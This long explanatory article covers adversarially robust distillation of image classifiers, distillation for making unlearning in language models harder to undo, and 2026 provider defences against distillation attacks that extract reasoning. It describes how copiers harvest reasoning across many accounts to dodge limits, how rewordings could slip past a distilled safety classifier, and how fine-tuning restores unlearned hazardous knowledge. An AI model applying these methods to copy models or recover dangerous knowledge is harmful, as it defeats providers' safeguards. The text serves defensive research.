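$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

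The two researchers set $\alpha = 0.9$ in their experiments, so the most uncertain image gets a label of 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for "outlier". An image half as uncertain gets 0.55 and 0.45. The student should then learn to answer "outlier" when an input looks unlike its training data, as many adversarial examples do. The researchers also added a term to the training loss to deal with very small changes.

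This design keeps little of distillation. It drops the high temperature, which was the main cause of saturated outputs. The student gets only one number per image from the teacher, so it no longer learns from the teacher which classes are similar.

On MNIST, the defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% as outliers. Three attacks fooled the undefended network between 90.8% and 96.0% of the time. Against the two older attacks, the fast gradient method and the 2015 attack, the defended network classified correctly or flagged a large share of the altered digits when their Euclidean distance from the originals was below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still succeeded at some settings. Attacks prepared on surrogate models did about as well as direct ones, which suggests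 that the new version of the defence relied less on gradient masking than the original.

Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary. They ran the two slower attacks on fewer images, and they did not test colour images, students smaller than their teachers or an attack built for the new defence. They also suggested combining their method with adversarial training, which has since become the basis of nearly all work on robust students.

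### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. This is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within the limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss low. In practice, the developer runs a PGD attack of about ten steps on each batch of images, then updates the weights once.

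The two-class example from the white-box tests shows why adversarial training is harder to satisfy by masking gradients. The ordinary network had a logit gap of 5 and a slope of 10, so the boundary was 0.5 away from the image. An attacker with a limit of 0.6 can push the gap down to −1, which gives a loss of about 1.3. Defensive distillation hid its gradients by inflating the logits, but if this network multiplies its logits by 100, the same attacker can push the gap to −100 and the loss rises to 100. To bring the loss close to zero, the network has to move the boundary more than 0.6 away from the image. Training only has this effect if the attack it uses is strong enough to find the worst case, which is why developers prefer PGD to a one-step method.

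A popular variant, TRADES, trains on the correct label for the unaltered image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's answers to the unaltered and altered versions. A weight on the penalty lets the developer trade accuracy for robustness.

Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones, so researchers began looking for ways to pass a large network's robustness on to a small one through distillation.

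### Putting a teacher into adversarial training

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* introduced a method, ARD, that minimises this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- $S^t$ and $T^t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at softmax temperature $t$, which was 30 for CIFAR-10.
- $\delta$ is the change that most increases the student's loss on the correct label. A ten-step attack finds it afresh for each batch, because the student keeps changing.
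- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer to the altered image is from the teacher's answer to the original.
- $t^2$ corrects for the temperature, as in ordinary distillation.
- $\ell$ is the usual loss on the correct label for the unaltered image. Most of the experiments set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes this term.

Defensive distillation gives the student and the teacher the same unaltered image, whereas ARD trains the student to give the teacher's answer for that image everywhere within $\epsilon$ of it. ARD training therefore moves the decision boundary itself.

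The paper's experiments make it possible to separate the contribution of the teacher from that of the altered images. All of these students are MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and the attack is a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 (8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel):

| Training | Teacher | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
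| Distillation on unaltered images | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Distillation on unaltered images | Robust ResNet-18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD | Robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Most of the student's robustness comes from training on the altered images. With them, even a teacher with no robustness produces a student that is right 44.61% of the time under attack. A robust teacher raises that by a few percentage points.

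The method in the second row takes less computation but is unreliable. A larger teacher, WideResNet-34-10, was more robust than the ResNet-18, yet its student scored only 21.69% under attack when it learned from unaltered images. A second version of that teacher, trained with a different form of adversarial training, produced a student that scored 5.46%. Putting even a little weight on the correct labels also makes the student much less robust. With the ResNet-18 teacher, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.99 cut the student's accuracy under attack from 38.21% to 28.36%, and reducing it to 0.95 cut it to 9.65%. A vendor's statement that a model was distilled from a robust teacher is therefore weak evidence that the model itself is robust.

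ARD's gains also held up against stronger attacks. A student that scored 50.42% in the standard test still scored 49.98% against an attack with 1,000 steps.

### What later methods changed

ARD uses the correct label to find the altered image and the teacher's soft label to train on it. A later method, RSLAD, uses the teacher's soft labels for both. AdaAD searches for the altered image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most. This takes more computation because the teacher has to run at every step of the search. ARD's teacher runs only on unaltered images, so its outputs can be stored in advance. IGDM can be added to such methods to also pass on information about the teacher's gradients.

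Some methods change how much the student relies on a teacher, or which teacher it uses, depending on the image. IAD gives the teacher less weight on altered images where the teacher's answers seem unreliable. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses two teachers, an ordinary one for unaltered images and a robust one for altered images.

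One research group published two further methods in October 2026. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CGARD, which searches for two altered versions of each image. One is hard for the student, and the other is at least as easy for the teacher as the original. The student learns from the teacher's answers to both. Training on either answer alone gave an accuracy of about 51.8% under AutoAttack, and training on both gave 52.46%.

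Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, also use the student to adjust the teacher. After ordinary robust distillation, they freeze the student and train the teacher for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to agree more closely with the student's predictions. They then train the student under the revised teacher for another 30 epochs.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student and a limit of 8/255. All the distilled students had the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 that scored 84.75% on unaltered images and 54.33% under AutoAttack.

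| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| TRADES | 82.17% | 49.18% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 83.78% | 52.65% |
| CARD, applied to AdaAD with IGDM | 84.06% | 53.10% |

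Distillation raised robust accuracy by up to five points over PGD training and usually raised ordinary accuracy too. The order of the last few rows is much less meaningful, because the same group reports 49.18% for TRADES in one paper and 47.63% in the other, a difference larger than the whole spread between AdaAD and CARD.

Even the best student is far from secure. It classifies about 84 of every 100 unaltered images correctly, but AutoAttack can alter 31 of those so that the student misclassifies them. The student is only 1.2 points less robust than its teacher, so a stronger teacher seems the natural way to improve it further.

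### Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tried this with public models from RobustBench, a ranking of robust classifiers. They used RSLAD to distil each one into a ResNet-18:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable training images |
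|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2021 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The students of the last two teachers scored lower than the 46.46% achieved by a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher.

The last column may help explain these results. A training image counts as transferable if altering it to attack the student leaves the teacher's answer closer to its answer under a direct attack than to its answer on the unaltered image. A very robust teacher hardly reacts to the student's altered images and stays almost certain of the correct class. Its soft label is then practically a hard label, and the student loses the main benefit of having a teacher. ARD, IAD, RSLAD and a fourth method, AKD, all scored within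 0.3 points of plain adversarial training (40.85%) when they used the Gowal teacher.

Students of overconfident teachers also show robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks partway through training on new images and then falls. To test whether confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into the Rebuffi teacher's answers. The students became steadily less stable under attack as the labels became more confident.

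SAAD weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered version. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. SAAD raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy to about 50.3% with either of the two bad teachers, compared with less than 45% for the best earlier method. With a good teacher, however, SAAD scored 52.69% and the best earlier method 52.55%. A developer who can choose the teacher therefore gains more from picking a good one than from using SAAD.

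A few months later, Lee and Chung (2026) returned to the cause in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 models of each of four architectures, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that all 60 models of an architecture misclassified under attack. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, they found 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images aren't faulty. They seem to depend on features that a small network can't represent robustly.

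A confident teacher can harm the student when training on images whose real features the student can't use. As in ordinary distillation, the gradient for a logit is the student's probability minus its target. If there are two classes and the student can't tell them apart, it gives each a probability of 0.5. A teacher that is certain of one class sets its target to 1, so the gradient for that class is −0.5 and persists until the student fits the image. Since the student can't use the real feature, it memorises noise in that image, which an attacker can later exploit. If the teacher also gives each class a probability of 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student doesn't try to fit the image.

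Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a two-layer network. With a confident teacher, the student's error under attack on new images stays at about one half or higher, which is no better than guessing, while with an undecided teacher it approaches zero. The proof assumes that the student cannot use one of the two features, so it shows that the mechanism can cause the failure but not how much of the failure it explains in a real network.

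Their experiments on real images support this. They distilled a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher into ResNet-18 students using five different methods. The students' accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the low-entropy teacher and 50.59% with the high-entropy one. Differences between methods were much smaller when the teacher was the same.

A developer can limit the damage by using the version of the student saved when it performed best in training. In the same experiment, the two teachers' students differed by 12.5 points in average accuracy under a 20-step attack at the end of training, but by about 5.8 points at their peaks.

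The 2026 analysis also gives developers a way to choose a teacher before distilling:

1. Train one reference model with PGD adversarial training, and keep the version with the best accuracy under attack.
2. Collect the training images that it still gets wrong under attack.
3. Attack each candidate teacher on those images with ten steps of PGD, and calculate the average entropy of its answers.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

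Across the public models that Lee and Chung tested, this figure predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with it. The rule only makes sense for teachers that are already accurate and robust, because a useless model that gives every class the same probability would get the highest score.

This account may also explain part of CARD's gain, because training the teacher to agree with the student should make the teacher less certain about images the student can't learn.

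### The price of robustness

The most visible drawback of robust training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the comparison on ResNet-18, the undefended network misclassified 4.7% of unaltered images, and the best robust student misclassified 15.9%. Robust training would therefore make a product worse if nobody had a reason to attack it.

Training also takes longer. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* reports times for MobileNetV2 on a single graphics card, a consumer model from 2018. The distilled students in this table all had the same robust WideResNet teacher, and the attack is again the 20-step one:

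| Training | Attack steps per update | Hours | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on unaltered images | 0 | 5.1 | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Fast-ARD | 1 | 5.2 | 83.5% | 37.1% |
| ARD | 4 | about 20 (estimate) | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| ARD | 10 | 41.1 | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 10 | 41.1 | 80.5% | 46.9% |

Fast-ARD saves time by using each gradient calculation both to alter the image and to update the weights. ARD with four steps matches adversarial training in about half the time, an estimate that assumes each step adds the same amount of time. The hours exclude the time spent training the teacher, which is zero for a developer who downloads one.

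Robust training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Lee and Chung tested SAAD students on six types of attack not used in their training, including larger pixel changes and different kinds of change. Accuracy fell from 50.35% under AutoAttack to 27.19% under these attacks, and for ARD students of the same teacher it fell from 40.79% to 18.25%. The students did better against attackers without access to gradients, getting 55% to 60% of images right against three attacks that only query the model, so these results show no sign of gradient masking.

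High accuracy under attack also doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines distillation with certified training, which aims for models whose robustness a program can prove. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to only 2/255, a student classified 68.39% of images correctly under attack, and the proof covered 65.08%. Its teacher did better under attack, at 72.41%, but the proof covered almost none of its answers. The trade-off was lower accuracy on unaltered images, at 79.21% for the student compared with 88.67% for the teacher.

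### Language models

Some distilled language models are classifiers. A safety classifier, for example, reads each request to a chatbot and blocks the harmful ones, and a small distilled one can do this with little compute. In outline, robust distillation would work here too. The developer would search for rewordings that get a harmful request past the student, then train the student to give each one the verdict that the teacher gives the original request. But text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel. An attacker can rewrite the whole request, and the search covers only the kinds of rewording that the developer thought of. The image results therefore can't be used to predict how well such a student would resist attack.

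For models with downloadable weights, distillation may also make unlearning harder to undo. Unlearning is a form of training that developers sometimes use to suppress dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Anyone with the weights can usually restore the knowledge by briefly fine-tuning the model on related text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the model after unlearning makes restoring the knowledge much slower.

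Their central experiment used small models, with Korean as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then taught two students to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both copied the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still holds most of the removed ability in its weights.

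A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random weights still relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model itself. Training a student from scratch is expensive, however. The researchers therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

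$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, from none at 0 to complete replacement of the weights at 1. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

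The results on a realistic task were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it distilled too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

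The method also depends on the student's starting point. Many developers distil into a base model that somebody else has trained on a large part of the web, as DeepSeek did with R1's students. If that base model already contains the dangerous knowledge, a careful choice of teacher won't remove it, as with the formerly bilingual student.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, written by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that robust unlearning probably can't be done with little compute, because networks don't store abilities in separable parts. On this view, removing knowledge requires heavy damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee the knowledge is gone. The co-author also hopes that distilling into a fresh student could avoid passing on a teacher's hidden traits, although research on subliminal learning suggests that different starting weights don't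 always prevent the transfer.

A commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an Alignment Forum post about the work, called the UNDO results underwhelming and objected that distilling an unlearned model is much like using it to filter harmful text out of the training data. Filtering does resist fine-tuning well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this on models of 1.8 billion parameters. Attackers needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge when the developer had removed individual medical words from the training data as when the developer had used RMU, a standard unlearning method. A developer training a model from scratch can filter the data without a teacher.

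The same commenter suggested applying unlearning techniques during the original training, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have since tested this idea. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. Their model, which had about one billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, and one with filtering followed by RMU needed 0.15 million. The improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model, so an attacker could easily train on that many. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare their model with a distilled one, so it remains unclear whether their method or distillation resists attack better.

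*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove visual knowledge from a model that handles images and text. Retraining the model on 20% of the forgotten data raised its accuracy on questions about that data from 29.3% to only 30.6%. The model recovered more when retrained on a larger share, and a determined attacker may well have more than 20%.

### Choosing a method on a fixed budget

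For a small image classifier such as the cheque reader, a developer could spend a limited training budget as follows.

1. **Decide which changes matter.** If nobody gains from a wrong answer, train for ordinary accuracy and stop here. Otherwise, include realistic changes in training. For cheques, these would be extra pen strokes and poor photographs as well as small changes to every pixel.
2. **Choose the largest student that the product can run.** A larger network can learn more of the difficult images. In the October 2026 tests, CGARD students scored 52.46% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 and 50.86% with the smaller MobileNetV2.
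3. **Train that student once without a teacher**, using PGD adversarial training. This version is the fallback product and the baseline for step 7, and it also identifies the images needed to choose a teacher. If the budget covers only one long run, skip this step and use a public teacher that has already produced good students of a similar size.
4. **Screen several public teachers by entropy.** This requires no further training, and the choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of method.
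5. **Pick the method that fits the remaining time.** Fast-ARD takes about as long as ordinary distillation. ARD with four attack steps takes roughly four times as long, and with ten steps eight times. AdaAD is worth trying if the teacher is small enough to run at every attack step. The newest methods add too little to justify a tight budget.
6. **Measure accuracy under attack during training**, on images kept out of both the training set and the final test, and keep the best version instead of the last.
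7. **Compare the result with the fallback from step 3**, using the full white-box procedure and some kinds of change that training left out. If the distilled student is no better, release the fallback.

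## Limiting and detecting attacks on a model in service

Even the best robust students misclassify many altered images, and robust training doesn't stop anyone from copying a model. A developer who runs the model on a server can take further measures, because they decide what each reply contains and can see who is asking. Most of these measures make attacks slower or more expensive without stopping them, and many also make the service worse for honest customers.

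### Returning less information

A service that returns only labels withholds the output scores that attackers use to estimate gradients, solve for a simple model's weights or train a student on soft labels. This gives much less protection against an attacker who trains a surrogate on the labels or runs a label-only search such as *HopSkipJumpAttack*.

Rounding is a compromise, and its effect depends heavily on the number of decimal places. For the car photograph, probabilities with four decimal places let a copier recover the soft labels at $T=20$ almost exactly. With two decimal places, the service would return 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, and the same calculation would give 0.56, 0.44 and 0 instead of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.26. The copier would no longer learn that a car looks slightly like a carrot. Rounding also hides small changes from a fraudster estimating gradients. The car's logit would have to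 fall by about 0.8, with the others unchanged, before the reported 0.99 became 0.98.

Random noise has a similar effect, but an attacker can weaken it by repeating a query and averaging the replies. If the noise in each reply is independent with standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ replies has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 queries reduce the noise tenfold. A developer can prevent this by always giving the same noisy reply to the same input, although an attacker can still average over slightly different inputs. Noise too small to change the top class has no effect on label-only attacks, and larger noise gives honest customers wrong answers.

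| What the service returns | What it slows | What it leaves largely untouched | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Gradient estimates, solving for weights, copying from soft labels | Surrogates trained on labels, label-only searches | They can't tell when the model is unsure |
| Rounded probabilities | The same attacks, but less so with more decimal places | As above | Unlikely classes appear impossible |
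| Noisy probabilities | The same attacks, until the attacker averages out the noise | As above | Confidence thresholds become less reliable |

For language models, the equivalent numbers are the log-probabilities of each token. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* notes that many providers once offered these but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

### Hiding the reasoning

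Developers of language models are more concerned about reasoning traces. In a test by Anthropic, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of those traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, gives these figures but not the student's score before training, so they don't show how much the student still learned from the summaries.

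Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine ways of changing a language model's answers. A teacher with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts, each defence altered the answers, and a student with 7 billion parameters learned from the result. Jiang measured what was left of the student's performance as

$$\text{distillation effectiveness} = \frac{\text{score of student trained on altered answers}}{\text{score of student trained on original answers}}$$

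so a value of 1 means that the defence had no effect. With three tests for each defence, there were 27 results, and only one was far from 1. When the teacher gave its final answers without the working, the student's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, an effectiveness of 0.46. The other 26 values lay between 0.93 and 1.03. They included results for:

- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded every answer. At the strongest setting, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly better than with no defence.
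- **Wrong answers.** The service deliberately gave a wrong answer to 30% of prompts. The student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its coding score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. Honest customers would have received the same wrong answers.

Removing the working didn't protect coding skills, probably because a program already contains most of the steps. The apparent conflict with Anthropic's result may arise because the two tests removed different things. Jiang's teacher ran with its separate reasoning mode off, so the defence removed only explanations and comments, whereas Anthropic compared full reasoning traces with summaries.

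Jiang's measure also leaves out the student's score before distillation. The student was already a capable model, so a value near 1 could mean either that the defence failed or that there was little to protect. The share of the gap closed, as defined for copying tests above, would distinguish these cases. Jiang tested only an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Attackers who check or filter the answers should do at least as well.

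O’Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for these tokens and need to see them when the model works on its own for long periods, since mistakes often show up there first. A summary preserves some of this warning, but the customer can't check what it omits.

### Making outputs poor teaching material

A developer can also try to give answers that are useful to customers but bad for training. For image classifiers, researchers proposed the "nasty teacher", a network trained to classify correctly while giving misleading probabilities. Its training loss is

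$$L = H(y, q^{(1)}) - \omega T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}, a^{(T)}\big)$$

where $q$ stands for the nasty teacher's probabilities, $a$ for those of a normal network with the same architecture, and $\omega$ for a small weight. The first term rewards correct answers. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the softened probabilities as far from the normal network's as it can without losing much accuracy. A student that copies them learns false similarities between classes.

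In 2021, Kundu, Sun and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, tested this defence with a "skeptical" student. The teacher's probabilities influence only an early part of the student's network, while the rest learns from the correct labels and from the student's own predictions. These are some of their results with a nasty ResNet-18 teacher:

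| Student and dataset | No teacher | Ordinary student | Skeptical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 69.24% | 7.13% | 66.62% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.55% | 75.00% | 77.33% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 90.12% | 88.13% | 90.37% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.07% | 53.60% | 65.76% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to ∼59.5%" is a gain of 59.5 percentage points, from 7.13% to 66.62% in the top row, not a share of lost accuracy recovered. That skeptical student was still less accurate than one with no teacher, so it had avoided the damage but gained nothing from the teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, the skeptical student did better than the one without a teacher, but it also learned from its own predictions, so the improvement may not have come from the teacher.

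The table also shows that nasty teachers don't reliably protect a model. They ruined the small student on CIFAR-100 but lowered the other students' accuracy by only 2 to 9.5 points. Training a ResNet-50 teacher to be nasty lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.04% to 76.57%. Customers who use the probabilities, like the bank that wants to know when the cheque reader is unsure, would get misleading ones. A copier who uses only the labels avoids the problem, because the labels are still mostly correct.

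*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning traces. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and this method changes the probabilities to

$$\tilde p(v) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(v) + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\Big)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's normal probability for token $v$, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, and $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. The developer calculates $\Delta$ using a small stand-in student and uses $\lambda$ to set how much harm the method aims for, with $\lambda=0$ leaving the model's output normal.

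*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* repeated the original experiments on school mathematics problems. When the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy, the student lost about 40%. The teacher's loss is large for a commercial service, and students recovered much of their lost accuracy when the attacker cleaned up the collected text. They recovered nearly all of it when the attacker could also send more queries.

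A defence of this type undermines any strict query limit if it makes the model wrong more often. Honest customers then have to ask again, so the provider has to allow more queries per customer, and an attacker can use the same allowance. The paper sets the attacker's budget at the number of queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers. For the stronger settings of $\lambda$, student models recovered almost completely within that budget.

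Some commercial services have nevertheless altered their outputs. The same paper reports that a 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed two such measures. One inserted descriptions of invented tools into the model's instructions, and the other summarised the model's reasoning between tool uses. The invented tools could mislead anyone who trains a model on the recorded sessions, but the leak didn't show how well they worked.

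### Watching the queries

Label-only searches are easy to notice because they send the same image over and over with tiny changes. The cheque reader's server could store a short numerical summary of each recent image and raise an alarm when an account sends many near-duplicates. An honest bank would occasionally set off the alarm, for example when a customer keeps photographing a cheque in bad light, so the threshold would have to allow for a few retries.

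This kind of monitoring is much weaker against transfer attacks. A fraudster who has prepared an image on a surrogate model may send only that one image. The queries used to build the surrogate are more varied than those of a label-only search and can look like ordinary digits.

With language models, even a request whose content looks suspicious may be innocent. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways that copiers obtain a model's reasoning, such as asking it to explain its solution to a hard problem, criticise somebody else's reasoning, or grade an answer and give its criteria. Teachers, students and software developers make the same requests every day.

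The pattern across requests is more informative than any single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. In the activity Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

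Attackers spread their queries across many accounts to get around per-account limits and lose less access with each ban. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. Over 90 days, that would be about seven a day, which is less than many honest developers send. A provider therefore has to link accounts by payment, network, timing and content. It also needs information from others, because the same operators use several providers and resellers.

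The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more heavily than their price would suggest, and traffic as heavy as a large company's. Honest businesses can show all of these patterns too, especially when they launch a product.

### False alarms, and what to do about an alarm

Even a small error rate causes many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning. A detector that catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would flag 9,000 attempts and 9,990 honest requests, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

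Banning an account after a single alarm would harm honest customers more than blocking the request that triggered it. If each honest request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. It makes more sense to block the individual request and investigate the account only when other evidence also suggests an attack.

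The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. There is little evidence that this works. In Jiang's tests, giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts hardly affected performance in mathematics or coding, although a company that targets only suspects could corrupt a much larger share. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. Altering responses is also unfair to honest customers suspected by mistake, who would get worse answers without knowing it and so have no reason to complain. An open refusal gives a copier some information, but an honest customer can appeal against it.

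### What companies reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic described new detectors, stricter checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, and the sharing of technical evidence with other companies. It didn't say how much any of these had reduced copying.

OpenAI's account of the July campaign shows how quickly the company responded. According to Johnson, the company saw low-level activity on 1 July and fully disrupted the operation on 28 July. It banned accounts, tightened controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring, and fixed the flaw that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. The operation kept growing during those four weeks, so the controls in place in early July didn't contain it. A count of suspicious users doesn't show how much reasoning they obtained or how many honest users OpenAI banned by mistake.

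Anthropic published a much more impressive figure in October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by copiers by about 90% to 99%. 许 describes measures of three types:

- **Control over reasoning.** Customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. The service now checks that the earlier conversation hasn't changed. Older models also can't read reasoning produced by newer ones.
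- **Detection of extraction attempts.** A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to obtain reasoning. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%.
- **Higher costs for repeat offenders.** Accounts that keep trying face stricter limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

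Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains the check on earlier messages and its drawbacks in more detail. Some applications have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation while it is running, such as shortening it, adding a reminder or changing the available tools. These applications now get an error unless their developers adapt them or choose to drop the affected reasoning. Dropping it can make the model write significantly more, which raises the price. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August. On some models, only the account that received a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse that reasoning. This makes it harder for attackers to carry on from a new account after a ban, and makes a leaked transcript less likely to expose private information.

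Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. The wide range suggests considerable uncertainty, but even a tenfold fall would be a large improvement. The figure covers reasoning but not ordinary answers or summaries, which can also be used to train a student model. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers switched to a method its detectors missed, the figure would fall even though extraction continued. Some distillers may also have moved to less protected services. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and urges other companies to adopt similar defences.

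Anthropic's losses make the account more credible. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and given up meaningful revenue. It points out that copiers are paying customers, so a provider with no defences keeps this money.

In November, OpenAI reported that in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei describes two of the measures behind the lower rate. Classifiers now check the instructions that the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and the service discards earlier reasoning if anyone edits the messages before it. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), which the site labels a machine-generated summary, adds that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and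 that the tests used six attack models.

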